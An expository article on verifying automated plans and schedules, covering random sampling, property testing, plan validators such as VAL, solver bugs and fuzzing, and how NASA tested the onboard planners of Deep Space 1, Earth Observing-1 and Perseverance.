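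Dodge and Romig developed their tables for telephone equipment, and Eypasch took his figures from surgery. Neither work reports how often reviewers find errors by sampling an automated schedule, so the figures for rosters are calculations, and real reviewers may find fewer errors.

Dodge and Romig suggest drawing a random sample by picking numbered chips from a mixing bowl. If a reviewer always reads the first 100 rows instead, a producer can perfect those rows and leave all 20 errors elsewhere, and every check will come back clean. Even honest developers will tend to clean up the rows that reviewers habitually read if they fix whatever reviewers complain about. If the producer can predict half of a 100-row sample and perfects those rows, only the other 50 can reveal any of the 20 errors, and the chance of missing them all rises from 82% to about 90%. The simplest protection is to draw the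 sample after the plan is final.

### Objects built for random probes

For some objects, a few random probes reveal much more. In *Spot-Checkers*, Ergün, Kannan and colleagues (1999) designed checks of a program's output that run much faster than anyone could read its input and output. They compare their method to highway patrols that stop cars at random points. Such checks of output are a form of *property testing*. In *A One-Sided Sublinear-Query Tester for Bounded-Degree 2SAT*, Yoshida (2026) describes property testing as distinguishing inputs that have a property from inputs that are far from having it, by inspecting only a small part of the input.

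Comparing random pairs of neighbours can miss a large error in a list that should be in ascending order. If someone takes a sorted list of a million different numbers and moves the second half in front of the first, only one neighbouring pair is out of order, although half the numbers would have to change to correct the list.

A better test picks a random position, reads the number there, and looks for that number by *binary search*. The search starts at the middle of the list, moves left if the number there is too large or right if it is too small, and keeps halving the remaining stretch. In a sorted list, this leads back to the chosen position within 20 steps. In the list with its halves swapped, the search fails for about half the numbers.

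Any two numbers that pass are in the right order, because their searches diverge at a number that lies between them or is one of them. The numbers that pass therefore form a sorted list. If at least 1% of the list would have to change for it to be sorted, at least 1% of the numbers fail, and by the rule of three, 300 random picks will find a failure with 95% probability. For a list of a million numbers, that takes about 6,000 reads. Raskhodnikova, who teaches these methods at Boston University, says the number of reads is generally proportional to (log n)/ε, where n is the length of the list and ε is the fraction that would have to change. A list with a few misplaced numbers can still pass.

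*Testing Formula Satisfaction* (Fischer, Goldhirsh and Lachish, 2012) studies a situation closer to checking a roster, in which the checker knows all the rules and samples only the values. The number of values the checker needs to sample does not grow with the size of the input if the values are yes-or-no, each appears only once in the rules, and each step of the rules combines a limited number of them. Rosters don't meet the second condition, since a single flight counts towards a pilot's hours, rest and days off.

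Short rules do not guarantee an easy test either. In *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005) constructed sets of rules in which each rule involves only three yes-or-no values. A checker may still have to read a constant fraction of the input to find three values that break a rule, even when the input is far from valid. The proof uses inputs that break one random rule out of a great many. Repairing that rule breaks others, so no small change makes the input valid. Almost every probe still finds nothing wrong, because only one rule is broken.

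A checker can add up several rules and test the total, which must come out wrong if exactly one of those rules is broken. In these rule sets, however, a total that covers many rules depends on a great many values, so this method saves the checker little reading. Real rosters may be easier to check than these constructions, although fixing one pilot's schedule can still force changes to others'.

Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid the difficulty by rewriting the problem. Stade (2026) explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* that a computer can translate a set of rules into a new set that is easier to spot-check. If some answer satisfies all the original rules, some answer satisfies all the new ones. If none does, every answer breaks at least a fixed fraction of the new rules. This fraction can be almost one-eighth with the best translation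 Stade cites. At 12%, checking 24 random rules, each involving three values, has a 95% chance of exposing a false claim that the original rules can be satisfied, however large the original problem was.

Goldwasser's *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* compares the rewriting to an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that damage can be detected. The checker is likely to catch an error even if a dishonest producer does everything possible to hide it.

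An ordinary schedule has no such redundancy, so one wrong row in a roster of 10,000 can leave the other 9,999 looking correct. The rewritten proof also shows only that some valid plan exists. To approve a particular plan, an operator needs what Stade describes as an *assignment tester*, which also checks that the plan is close to a valid one. A plan that passes can still contain a few wrong rows. Producing either kind of proof requires the complete plan and a formal statement of every rule, and an operator who has both can usually run a validator over every row instead.

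## Programs that check plans, and tests of those programs

Most planning competitions have used VAL, a validator that began as the tool for judging the roughly 5,000 plans in the 2002 International Planning Competition. *Validating plans with continuous effects* (Howey and Long, 2003) reports that all entrants also relied on VAL while developing their planners.

VAL also gave the entrants a shared interpretation of PDDL. Without one, two teams could each prove their planner correct and still disagree about which plans are valid, because each proof would assume that team's own interpretation.

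### How VAL checks a timed plan

Most actions in a real plan take time, so VAL first divides the plan at every instant when an action starts or ends. At each instant, as Howey, Long and Fox (2004) explain in *VAL*, it takes up to three steps in a fixed order:

1. It checks that every condition that had to hold since the previous instant did hold throughout.
2. It updates any quantities that have been changing, such as a battery's charge.
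3. It confirms the preconditions of the actions that start or end at that instant, and applies their effects.

The plan is valid if every step succeeds and the final state meets the goals. At 13:30 in the rover plan, VAL would confirm that the battery had stayed at or above 40% since 12:30, set its level to 50%, and then end the drive.

Two actions may start or end at the same instant only if neither changes a fact that the other needs. Howey and Long doubt that anyone could guarantee the order in which a machine carries out two simultaneous actions, so VAL rejects a plan that depends on that order.

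The first step is hardest when a quantity changes at a varying rate. Howey and Long's example is a generator that must run for 100 time units and burns one unit of fuel in each. It holds only 60 units of fuel, so it needs refilling from 25-unit tanks while it runs. A tank drains quickly at first and then more slowly, and the first one takes 25 time units to empty. If refuelling begins when the generator has been running for five time units, its fuel level *t* units later is

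55 + t − 0.04t².

The level is 55 both when refuelling starts and when it ends, so a check at those two moments would find nothing wrong. In between, the level would reach 61.25, which exceeds the generator's capacity of 60. VAL detects the overflow by solving for the times when the level equals 60, which are t = 6.91 and t = 18.09. Starting the refuelling 1.25 time units later is just enough to prevent the overflow.

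If VAL missed one of these solutions, it could accept a plan that overflows the generator. Howey and Long therefore chose an algorithm that reliably finds every solution when the formula is a polynomial, as it is here. VAL approximates some other formulas with polynomials.

Later versions of VAL could handle events that nobody schedules, such as a bath overflowing because someone left the tap on. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), in *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events*, warn that rounding errors can then have more serious effects. Suppose an alarm goes off if a tank's level reaches zero, and the level just touches zero before rising again. A tiny rounding error determines whether the alarm goes off, which may affect everything later in the plan.

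A model of a bouncing ball contains infinitely many events in a finite time, because each bounce is an event and the bounces become shorter and shorter. VAL either fails unpredictably or never finishes when it checks a plan that uses such a model. Its developers decided that this was not worth fixing, since few real problems need such models.

### What VAL reports when a plan fails

By default, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. This is little help with a long plan, because an action with a complicated precondition may fail only because a machine was not switched on. VAL can also list the unmet conditions and produce a report with a chart of the activities and graphs of the changing quantities.

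Howey, Long and Fox (2005), in *Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations*, tried this on plans for Beagle 2, a small Mars lander. The lander's operators already had a partial description of its activities, in a form close enough to PDDL that a simple program could translate it. The resulting domain model grew to nearly 70 actions. Beagle 2 failed on landing in December 2003, so the plans were never carried out.

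In one exercise, a person planned a close-up photograph of a rock and then a set of microscope images. VAL found that nothing in the plan focused the microscope or moved the arm to the rock. Software built around VAL then suggested repairs, one round at a time so that the person could accept or reject each one. Its first suggestion moved the arm too late for the focusing. Its second moved the arm during the photograph, when the arm has to stay still. The third round produced a valid plan:

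| Activity | First plan (seconds from start) | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Move arm to close-up position | 500–1,300 | 500–1,300 |
| Take close-up photograph | 1,400–1,530 | 1,301–1,431 |
| Move arm to the rock | Missing | 1,432–1,632 |
| Focus microscope | Missing | 1,633–3,615 |
| Take microscope images | 3,550–20,850 | 3,616–20,916 |

The same final plan failed when the battery started the day close to its minimum charge. The instruments drew power before the sun had recharged the battery, and VAL's graph showed the charge falling below the limit early in the plan. Moving all the activities to later in the day fixed the problem, but the repair software could not yet find that solution, so a person had to. If the battery reading is wrong, VAL may approve a plan that will drain the battery.

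### The Deep Space 1 checker

Before a planner flew on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, engineers ran thousands of its test plans through a checker built for it. Feather, who built the checker, and Smith, an expert on the planner who used the checker, report that it took about two minutes per plan.

The team expected the planner's constraints to keep changing, so Feather wrote a program that translated them into database queries and could be rerun after each change. One constraint required every idle period of the probe's engine to start exactly when one period of thrust ended and to end exactly when another began. The program turned this into two queries, one for the start of the idle period and one for the end, so that a failure would show which was wrong.

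The planner's experts wanted more than a pass or fail, so whenever a plan met a constraint, the checker reported why. If an idle period had to follow every period of thrust, for example, the checker listed the idle period that followed each one. It also marked constraints that a plan met only because they never applied. A plan in which the engine never fires satisfies every rule about firing it, but doesn't test those rules. Each plan covered a limited period, such as a week, so the checker also listed any conditions that it would have to check in the next plan.

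Feather was not an expert on the planner, and at first he often misunderstood its notation. Real faults were so rare that when the checker reported many, he assumed he had made a mistake. Missed faults were harder to notice, so he planted errors in good plans to see whether the checker found them. He also compared the checker's results with the planner's record of which constraints had led to each activity. Both had to contain the same constraints.

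A checker that translated the planner's constraints could not detect whether they were the right ones. The planner's language allowed only certain forms of rule, so engineers sometimes had to split a simple rule into several that the planner would accept. Suppose a rover must never drive with its drill out, but its planner accepts only rules about the order of activities. An engineer might write that every drive must come after the rover stows its drill. If a plan has the rover stow the drill, take it out again and then drive, the plan obeys this rule, and a checker that translates the rule will pass it.

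The database language was less restrictive, so Smith could often write the original rule as a single query, such as "is there any drive during which the drill is out?" If a plan passed all the translated rules but the query found a violation, someone had split the rule incorrectly. Feather and Smith report that these extra checks took very little time to add.

### Faults in the checkers

In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich showed in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* that VAL could accept an incorrect plan. In their example, an action requires a relation to hold between two objects named OA and OB. VAL treated this condition as met when the relation held between two different objects, named O and AOB. Both pairs of names become OAOB when the space between them is removed.

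VAL also sometimes rejected a valid plan if one of its actions had no preconditions. INVAL, a validator another researcher wrote to follow the PDDL definition more closely, never finished on some inputs. None of these three faults showed up on problems from past planning competitions, although VAL crashed on 111 of those problems. Years of use in competitions had therefore not exposed the fault that let bad plans through.

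Abdulaziz and Lammich built a validator and proved mathematically that it works. They first used the proof assistant Isabelle to define a valid plan, which took 50 lines, compared with 224 for the relevant code in VAL. They then wrote a faster program in stages and proved that its verdicts always match the definition. On most competition problems it ran about as fast as VAL, but on the slowest set its longest run took 5 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for VAL's.

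The proof does not cover the part of the program that reads the files, and a person still has to judge whether the 50 lines are right. That can be hard because PDDL is ambiguous in places. For example, a modeller can declare that one type of object belongs under "either" of two others, and validators seem to interpret this differently. Abdulaziz and Lammich left the feature out.

Their validator handles only plans without durations. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, extended the approach to plans with durations. VAL requires a minimum gap, set by the user, between actions that could interfere with each other. If the gap is too large, VAL rejects otherwise valid plans. The new validator uses exact fractions, so it doesn't need this setting.

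The new validator gave the same verdict as VAL on every test and took at most a second each time. That agreement is only modest evidence for VAL, because the tests were again competition problems. The verified validators also cover less than VAL. Neither supports quantities that change, so neither could check the rover's battery rule.

Proofs like these take a lot of work, but AI now does much of it. Wang and Abdulaziz estimate that the 2022 validator and its definitions take up about 6,500 lines. When they extended their own work on unsolvable planning problems to problems that involve numbers, AI wrote 99% of the 15,800 new lines.

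PPS (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) is a newer option for plans with continuous change and unscheduled events. It moves time forward in equal steps of a length the user chooses, can print the complete state of the world at each step, and stops at the first action that cannot take place. One sample report on a railway plan identifies the action that failed at time 290, lists goals the plan did not reach, such as a particular train having stopped, and estimates how far the plan was from reaching them.

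Moving in steps avoids VAL's difficult equations, but a long step can skip a short violation. The generator in Howey and Long's example overflows from about time 13 to time 24, so checks at times 0, 25 and 50 would miss the overflow. A user can run PPS again with a shorter step to see whether the result changes.

### Wrong answers from solvers

A validator will detect an infeasible schedule, but it needs a certificate from the solver to detect a false claim that no schedule exists or that a schedule is optimal.

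Rounding is one cause of error. Most solvers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so they have to tolerate small violations. SCIP, an open-source solver for problems with whole-number variables, measures a violation relative to the size of the numbers in the constraint. If the tolerance is one part in a million, a schedule can exceed a limit of 5,000,000 by almost 5 and still count as feasible. A validator with a stricter tolerance would reject it, so an operator has to decide which violations matter.

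MIPLIB, a standard collection of test problems, marks 193 of them as numerically troublesome, partly because different solvers gave inconsistent results. A solver like SCIP repeatedly splits a problem into cases, and closes a case when it finds a solution or calculates that the case cannot contain a better one. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, used exact arithmetic to recheck every decision to close a case that SCIP made on 57 easy problems and 50 that earlier researchers had chosen for their numerical difficulty.

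In the vast majority of runs, SCIP made every decision correctly. When it did make mistakes on a difficult problem, it had usually closed fewer than ten cases wrongly. Some of these mistakes did no harm, because SCIP later found a solution good enough to justify closing the case. These results suggest that rounding rarely leads to wrong decisions, but Hoen and Gleixner tested a simplified form of SCIP that lacked many of the full solver's techniques.

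*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* introduced an exact mode that prevents rounding errors from invalidating its conclusions, for problems whose constraints and objective are weighted sums of the variables. To save time, the mode still uses ordinary arithmetic for many steps, but rounds each result in the direction that keeps the conclusion valid.

Exact arithmetic does not prevent programming errors, and SCIP has grown to over a million lines of code. *MIP-DD* (Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner, 2024) describes a tool for tracking down such errors. The tool starts with a problem that the solver gets wrong, removes part of it and runs the solver again. If the answer is still wrong, the tool leaves that part out and tries removing another. It reduced one problem from 3,117 variables and 1,293 constraints to 7 variables and 4 constraints in 48 minutes. Early versions helped with 24 of the 51 bugs developers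 fixed in this part of SCIP over several releases.

One of these bugs had gone unsolved for more than three years after a user reported it. Under certain settings, SCIP gave an incorrect solution. In the reduced problem, a person can find the cause with a calculator. Before its main search, SCIP works out how large parts of a constraint can get. Here, four terms can reach at most

76,800 + 89,600 + 30,720 + 116,480 = 313,600,

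but SCIP calculated 153,600, and its later steps relied on that figure.

Certificates help developers too. *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021) points out that they can expose wrong results that do not make the solver crash.

Other researchers look for bugs by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They have done this most thoroughly with SMT solvers, which decide whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If two solvers give contradictory answers for the same conditions, at least one is wrong.

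*On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) reports a year of fuzzing two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4. The solvers' developers confirmed 819 separate bugs, of which 184 could lead to wrong answers and 489 occurred under default settings. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) found another 29 critical bugs across three mature solvers.

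Fuzzing can find defects quickly. In *Testing and Debugging Techniques for Answer Set Solver Development* (2010), researchers ran six solvers for another kind of logical problem on almost 20,000 generated inputs. The tests took about 40 minutes per solver and exposed defects in five of the six.

Researchers are still finding bugs this way. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month campaign against Z3, CVC4's successor cvc5, and other programs, including compilers and a database. The campaign led to 135 bug reports, 128 of them about previously unknown bugs. By the time of writing, developers had confirmed 107 of these and fixed 74.

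These counts show that even widely used solvers have bugs, which is a good reason to check each answer separately. They do not measure how often a solver will get an ordinary roster or dispatch wrong, because fuzzers are designed to produce strange inputs, and everyday problems may never trigger most of the bugs.

### What the checker shares with the planner

A checker may miss a mistake that it shares with the planner. The checker PPS, for example, uses the same software library as ENHSP, a planner for the same kind of problem. Scala and colleagues chose the library because it is well tested and widely used. But if the library misreads a rule, ENHSP may produce a bad plan and PPS may approve it. An operator who uses ENHSP would get stronger evidence that a plan is valid from a checker with separate code.

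Separate code is still not enough if both programs read the same domain model. The table takes the rover that must never drive with its drill out, and compares three ways of checking its plans:

| Mistake | Checker that shares the planner's code | Separate checker that reads the same rules | Original rule as a separate query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's search ignores a rule about the drill | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the rover drives with the drill out |
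| The planner's code misreads the rules | May miss it | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| An engineer splits the original rule incorrectly | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
| The drill is also unsafe when stowed, and no rule says so | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Even a separately written query may not be fully independent. Feather learned what the Deep Space 1 constraints meant from the planner's experts, so if they had misunderstood the spacecraft, he would probably have repeated the mistake in his checker.

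An independent model can also make plans harder to repair. NASA's MAPGEN used a separate, purpose-built model of the Mars rovers' power supply. Howey and colleagues, who had put Beagle 2's power supply directly into the domain model, note that the separate model was highly accurate. But the planner had no access to how that model computed its results, so it was hard to predict which changes would bring a plan back within the power limits.

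## Testing the planner when no one sees the plan before it runs

A validator on the ground can reject a bad plan before it reaches a spacecraft, but a spacecraft that makes its own plans may carry them out before anyone on Earth has seen them. Mission managers then have to approve the planner in advance, based mainly on tests. NASA has done this for the Deep Space 1 probe, the Earth Observing-1 satellite and the Perseverance rover, and the three teams chose their tests in quite different ways.

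### Choosing tests for the Remote Agent

Remote Agent, the software that controlled Deep Space 1 for a few days in May 1999, had three main parts: a planner, an *executive* that carried out the plans by sending commands to the spacecraft, and a program that diagnosed faults. When the executive needed a plan, it requested one, typically allowed the planner one to four hours, and ran the result without human review.

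Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, write that the planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by running out of time without producing one. The team could detect these failures fairly easily, using its plan checker for the first and a clock for the second, but choosing the test cases was harder.

The team described the planner's input with 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the state of the camera and the time the spacecraft needed to turn. Some parameters could take infinitely many values, so a test engineer picked a few for each, often just a high, a middle and a low one. These values still gave about 31 billion combinations, although some could not occur in practice.

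The team used two methods to choose a small number of combinations. *All-pairs testing* includes every pair of values, for any two parameters, in at least one test. The other method starts from a baseline that is known to work and changes one value at a time. Suppose there are only three parameters: the camera is on or off, the thrust is low or high, and the turn is short or long. Each method then needs four tests:

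| Test | All-pairs set | One-change set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On, low, short | On, low, short (baseline) |
| 2 | On, high, long | Off, low, short |
| 3 | Off, low, long | On, high, short |
| 4 | Off, high, short | On, low, long |

Any two values from different parameters, such as "off" and "long", appear together somewhere in the all-pairs column. The two sets together cover every possible combination except one of the eight, which has the camera off, high thrust and a long turn, so neither set would reveal a bug that needs all three of those values at once.

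All-pairs testing saves much more work when there are many parameters, because the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Smith and colleagues note that a few hundred tests can cover a system with 80 or more parameters. But each test differs from the baseline in several ways, so the cause of a failure is hard to identify. In a one-change test, the cause must involve the value that changed. When an all-pairs test failed, the team first checked whether a bug already found by a one-change test could explain it.

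The two methods produced 126 all-pairs tests and 119 one-change tests, and the team added 22 tests of the planner's connections with other software. (Smith and colleagues give the total as 289, although these figures add up to 267.) Each round of testing took almost six work-weeks. Running the tests took only about half a day of that, so faster computers would have helped very little. Updating and debugging the tests after software changes took three weeks, and reviewing the results took another week and a half.

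The table shows how the team found 193 bugs. The last column includes the 22 connection tests and bugs that developers came across during their own work.

| Type of bug | One-change tests | All-pairs tests only | Found otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Connections with other software | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

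The designed tests found 129 of the bugs, and the one-change tests alone found most of those. All-pairs testing helped most in finding failures to produce a plan in time, probably because these often arise when several constraints interact. The team concluded that testing every combination of three values would find even fewer new bugs.

These figures cover only the bugs that somebody found. Testers of ordinary software can measure how much of the code their tests have run, but Smith and colleagues knew of no such measure for a planner's domain model. They suggested counting how many of the model's constraints the tests exercise, or planting faults to see how many the tests catch. Without such a measure, they could not judge objectively how reliable the planner was.

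### What the planned tests missed

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that more problems appeared in 1999, after the main tests, and led to 22 requests to change the planner, mostly because it could not find a plan in time. The testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took over an hour. Changes requested by the mission also led the team to compress its six-day scenario into two days, which removed the slack between activities. All-pairs testing could not reliably find one bug because it depended on three values at once: the time needed to start the engine, the length of a turn and the time until the next navigation pictures.

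It was too late to redo the whole test programme, so the team concentrated on when the spacecraft might need a new plan. This could be any of the 172,800 seconds in the two days. Engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 moments when the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments.

These tests revealed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of the possible start times, roughly 14 minutes of the two days. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened. The results were far more specific than those of the earlier tests, but they applied to only one fixed scenario and relied on the engineers having found all the important moments.

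By this stage the team did not always fix the bugs it found, because any change could introduce new faults and there was little time to retest. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and restrict the planner's inputs so that the bug would not matter. Controllers could also shut down Remote Agent with a single command, so the tests did not have to prove that it would never go wrong.

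### The deadlock in flight

Remote Agent took control on 17 May. Controllers soon noticed that the planner was abandoning and retrying choices much more often than in a ground test under supposedly identical conditions. They later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the copy on the ground. The planner was therefore solving a slightly different problem, but it still produced a correct plan.

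The next morning, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine on time. The planner had done its job, but the executive had stopped partway through the plan. Two of its tasks were in a *deadlock*, in which each waits for the other:

1. The first task checked a counter to see whether a new signal had arrived. None had.
2. Before the first task went to sleep, the second task sent a signal.
3. The first task had already made its check, so it went to sleep and missed the signal.
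4. The second task waited for a reply, which the first would send only after waking up.

The executive should have combined the check and the decision to sleep into a single uninterruptible step. The deadlock had never occurred in thousands of runs on the ground, or in more than 300 hours on the flight system testbed. By the rule of three, even 3,000 clean runs would show only that fewer than about one run in 1,000 leads to a deadlock. That bound also assumes the same timing in flight as on the ground, and timing can change with whatever else the computer is doing.

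The team had achieved about 70% of its objectives by then. It quickly wrote a correction to the code, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not had enough testing. Instead, they approved a new six-hour scenario for the planner, which the team had designed and tested overnight, and Remote Agent completed the remaining objectives that Friday.

The planner showed no faults in flight, but it made only a few plans there, so the flight is weak evidence of how often it would fail. The tests had also concentrated on the domain models. According to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*, the team had tested the general software beneath those models, including the part that deadlocked, mostly as a side effect.

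### What model checking adds

A *model checker* checks every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. If the system runs several tasks at once, this includes every order in which their steps can occur, so the checker can find a deadlock that occurs only with very unlikely timing.

A NASA group had tried this on part of the executive in 1997, two years before the flight. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe the work in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The group spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model. Each search of the model then took at most 20 seconds and covered up to 200,000 states. The group found five errors, four of which involved the timing of simultaneous tasks. In one, as in the later deadlock, a task left a gap between checking for a signal and going to sleep. After this work ended, programmers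 made the same mistake in new code, which failed in flight.

After the deadlock, the group wanted to know whether it could have found the fault beforehand. The Remote Agent team gave it the executive's code on a Friday without revealing where the fault was. Some members read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. Others, who did not know what these readers suspected, built a simplified model of those lines, and by Sunday they had found the deadlock with the model checker.

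This is good evidence that model checking can find such faults quickly, but the search was easier than one for an unknown bug because the group knew that a fault existed and that it involved communication between the planner and the executive. Some members also recognised the pattern from 1997. Both models were simplified by hand, so they could have left out other errors.

An engineer can also use a model checker on a planner's domain model. For the rover whose planner requires it only to stow its drill at some point before driving, the search has three situations to explore if the drill starts out:

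| Situation | How the rover gets there | Does the rule allow driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Drill out, never stowed | Start | No |
| Drill in | Stow the drill | Yes |
| Drill out again | Stow the drill, then take it out | Yes |

Tests would reveal the loophole in the last row only if the planner happened to produce a plan that used it, but a model checker checks every plan the rules allow. Someone must still specify that driving with the drill out is forbidden.

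Real domain models are much harder to search, because each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, and battery levels and clock times add many more. Smith and colleagues thought it might be possible to prove that a domain model guarantees certain requirements, but they thought no method could do so in general. Even a perfect domain model would not have prevented the deadlock, because the fault was in the executive.

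### Random tests and layers of protection on Earth Observing-1

The satellite Earth Observing-1 photographed the Earth. Its onboard planner could respond to what the pictures showed, for example by scheduling more pictures of an erupting volcano. *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent* (Cichy, Chien and colleagues, 2004) describes how the team tested the planner with limited time and money. They could tolerate a missed picture but not damage to the satellite, so they concentrated on safety.

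Before the main tests, the team compared the planner's output with commands that human operators had sent for the same requests. If the planner put two commands in a different order than the operators had, the domain model might be missing a constraint. The comparison let the team check the model's rules, at least for activities the satellite had already carried out.

The full tests each covered seven days of operation. Even with just one normal and one failure value for each parameter, testing every combination would have taken over 68 billion runs of a few hours each. The team started from a standard week and built three sets of tests:

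- **Baseline tests** used the expected activities and values, so any unexpected result was easy to trace.
- **Random tests** drew values from a bell curve around the expected ones. An eclipse normally lasted 30 minutes, for example, and about 95% of the random values would fall between 25 and 35. Other versions of these tests favoured unusual or extreme values.
- **Environmental tests** also changed conditions while the plan was running, such as by introducing a fault on the satellite.

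The team simulated more than six years of operation in six months. Before a version of the software could fly, it had to complete a simulated year on ordinary computers, a month on computers with the flight operating system and a week on the flight testbeds, all without an identified failure.

Unlike the hand-picked tests for Deep Space 1, random tests can give an upper bound on the failure rate if the simulated conditions resemble those in flight. But the bound from these runs is loose. A year without failures contains 52 weekly tests, so by the rule of three, the 95% confidence bound still allows failures in up to about 6% of weeks. The week without failures on the flight testbeds is a single test, which at the same confidence level rules out only failure rates above 95%.

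The team therefore did not rely on the planner alone. One instrument could overheat if it stayed on for more than 19 minutes. The planner had to schedule a command to turn it off in time, the executive would turn it off if that command never came, and the satellite's original flight software would shut it down if both failed.

These layers were not fully independent, because the team generated some of the executive's checks automatically from the planner's rules. In one example, Cichy and colleagues write that an instrument's cover must be open during calibration, but both the planner's rule and the generated check require it to be "closed". The mismatch may be only an error in the paper, but it shows how a generated check can repeat a mistake in the planner's rule.

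To catch such mistakes, the team built a safety monitor independently of both models. It checked the commands sent to the satellite against the safety rules. It could still miss a danger that the engineers had overlooked when they wrote those rules.

The planner made its first observation in January 2004. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, report that it was in operational use for more than 12 years, until 2017. This record is much stronger evidence of reliability than the tests could provide, but the people who had to approve the first flight did not have it.

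### A planner designed to be testable

People on Earth still choose the activities for Perseverance's onboard planner, their priorities and when each may run. The planner takes the activities in order of priority and places each where it satisfies the constraints. It never goes back to move an activity it has already placed. A second program starts activities earlier or later as conditions change, and if the change is large enough, the planner produces a new schedule.

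This method may miss a better schedule, or leave out an activity that would fit if an earlier one were moved. The team chose it mainly because the rover's processor is slow and also runs other critical tasks. The method also avoids the endless retrying that often kept the Remote Agent's planner from finishing in time.

The team considered the cost of testing when it chose between designs. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, gives two examples:

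- The planner originally used a search to work out when to start heating a device. The team replaced this with a table, which takes a fixed time to consult, and could then prove that the planner always finishes.
- The planner must leave a gap before the next activity it schedules, because calculating a schedule takes time. The team developed a way to adjust this gap automatically, but decided that the benefit did not justify the extra complexity and testing.

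The team also introduced the planner's abilities in stages. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes a first release that kept activities in the order people had chosen and changed only their times. The second release added reordering, after the team had experience with the simpler version. Some other features, including one that would let scientists give a preferred time for an activity, are in the software but will remain switched off because their value did not justify the work of testing them and preparing staff to use them.

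### Testing one capability at a time

Reich and Chien argue that varying a standard scenario, as the Earth Observing-1 team did, would not have been enough for Perseverance. The rover is more complex than the satellite, and conditions on Mars are less predictable than in orbit. A late drive or a cold motor can also change every later schedule that day. The Perseverance team instead tested individual capabilities, such as heating, battery management and waking the rover.

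Engineers grouped the tests into *verification activities*, each of which provided evidence for certain requirements. Parjan and Gaines report that 32 activities covered 154 requirements for the first release. Reich and Chien count 35 activities, 182 test cases, and 139 requirements and guidance items. The counts may differ because they cover different periods or use different categories.

One group of tests checked what happens when an activity depends on others. In one test, activity C could run only if A had succeeded and B had finished. D could run once C had either finished or been removed from the schedule, and E depended on D in the same way. A test engineer deliberately made A fail. The planner correctly removed C and still ran D and E. If D and E had each required the preceding activity to finish, A's failure would have prevented both from running.

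Another group tested the limit on how many activities the planner considers at once. The engineers set the limit to 10 in a plan with 20 activities, and made one of the first 10 impossible by giving it a time that had already passed. That activity should not count toward the limit, so the planner should consider the eleventh activity immediately. The eleventh appeared in the first schedule, as expected.

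The campaign identified 57 anomalies. Several of the critical ones involved heating, which depends on the temperature, the time of day and whether the rover is asleep. For each anomaly, the team either corrected the software and repeated the test, or found a workaround, such as a new flight rule. A workaround can make operation safe without correcting the planner, but only if people follow the new rule.

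Tests of this kind show that the planner meets particular requirements in particular cases, but they show less about what happens when many capabilities interact on an ordinary day. To test this, the team converted real plans from earlier in the rover's Mars mission (days 100 to 600) and ran them with the new planner in control. The plans included drives, sampling and scientific observations.

The team had so many real plans that it dropped the random tests it had intended to run, although Reich and Chien say that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Real plans contain combinations of activities that a test engineer might not think of. However, people had written them for the old system, with fixed times and generous margins, so the team could not learn from them what people would ask for once the planner gave them more freedom.

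### Three trials and a change of routine

Most of the tests used simulated hardware, so the team also had to show that the results applied to the real rover. It held two tests on Perseverance's twin on Earth in 2022, followed by three short trials on Mars between May and July 2023:

1. The planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that did not move any equipment. It started some early or late and stopped others that ran too long.
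2. The planner managed communication with Earth, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities.
3. The planner controlled the rover for a whole Martian day and carried out real engineering and scientific work.

All three trials succeeded, but they did not test whether staff could produce new plans at the usual pace, because the team had prepared the plans well in advance. A two-week rehearsal in August tested that, with the twin rover carrying out the plans. The team met nearly all its objectives but only partly met one, which concerned heating that continued from one plan into the next.

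More than 150 people also took a seven-session course on the new system. For about the first six months, each planning shift included a specialist who understood the planner's behaviour and could help colleagues write suitable constraints. Waldram says these specialists helped staff move from training to the new way of working. The planner took over regular operation on 5 October 2023.

### The record on Mars

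By 25 September 2025, according to Chien, the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 Martian days. It had run its scheduling process 10,688 times, or about 16 times a day. Reich and Chien had earlier reported 5 to 55 runs a day. In that time, the rover completed 11,864 activities and drove 17.4 kilometres.

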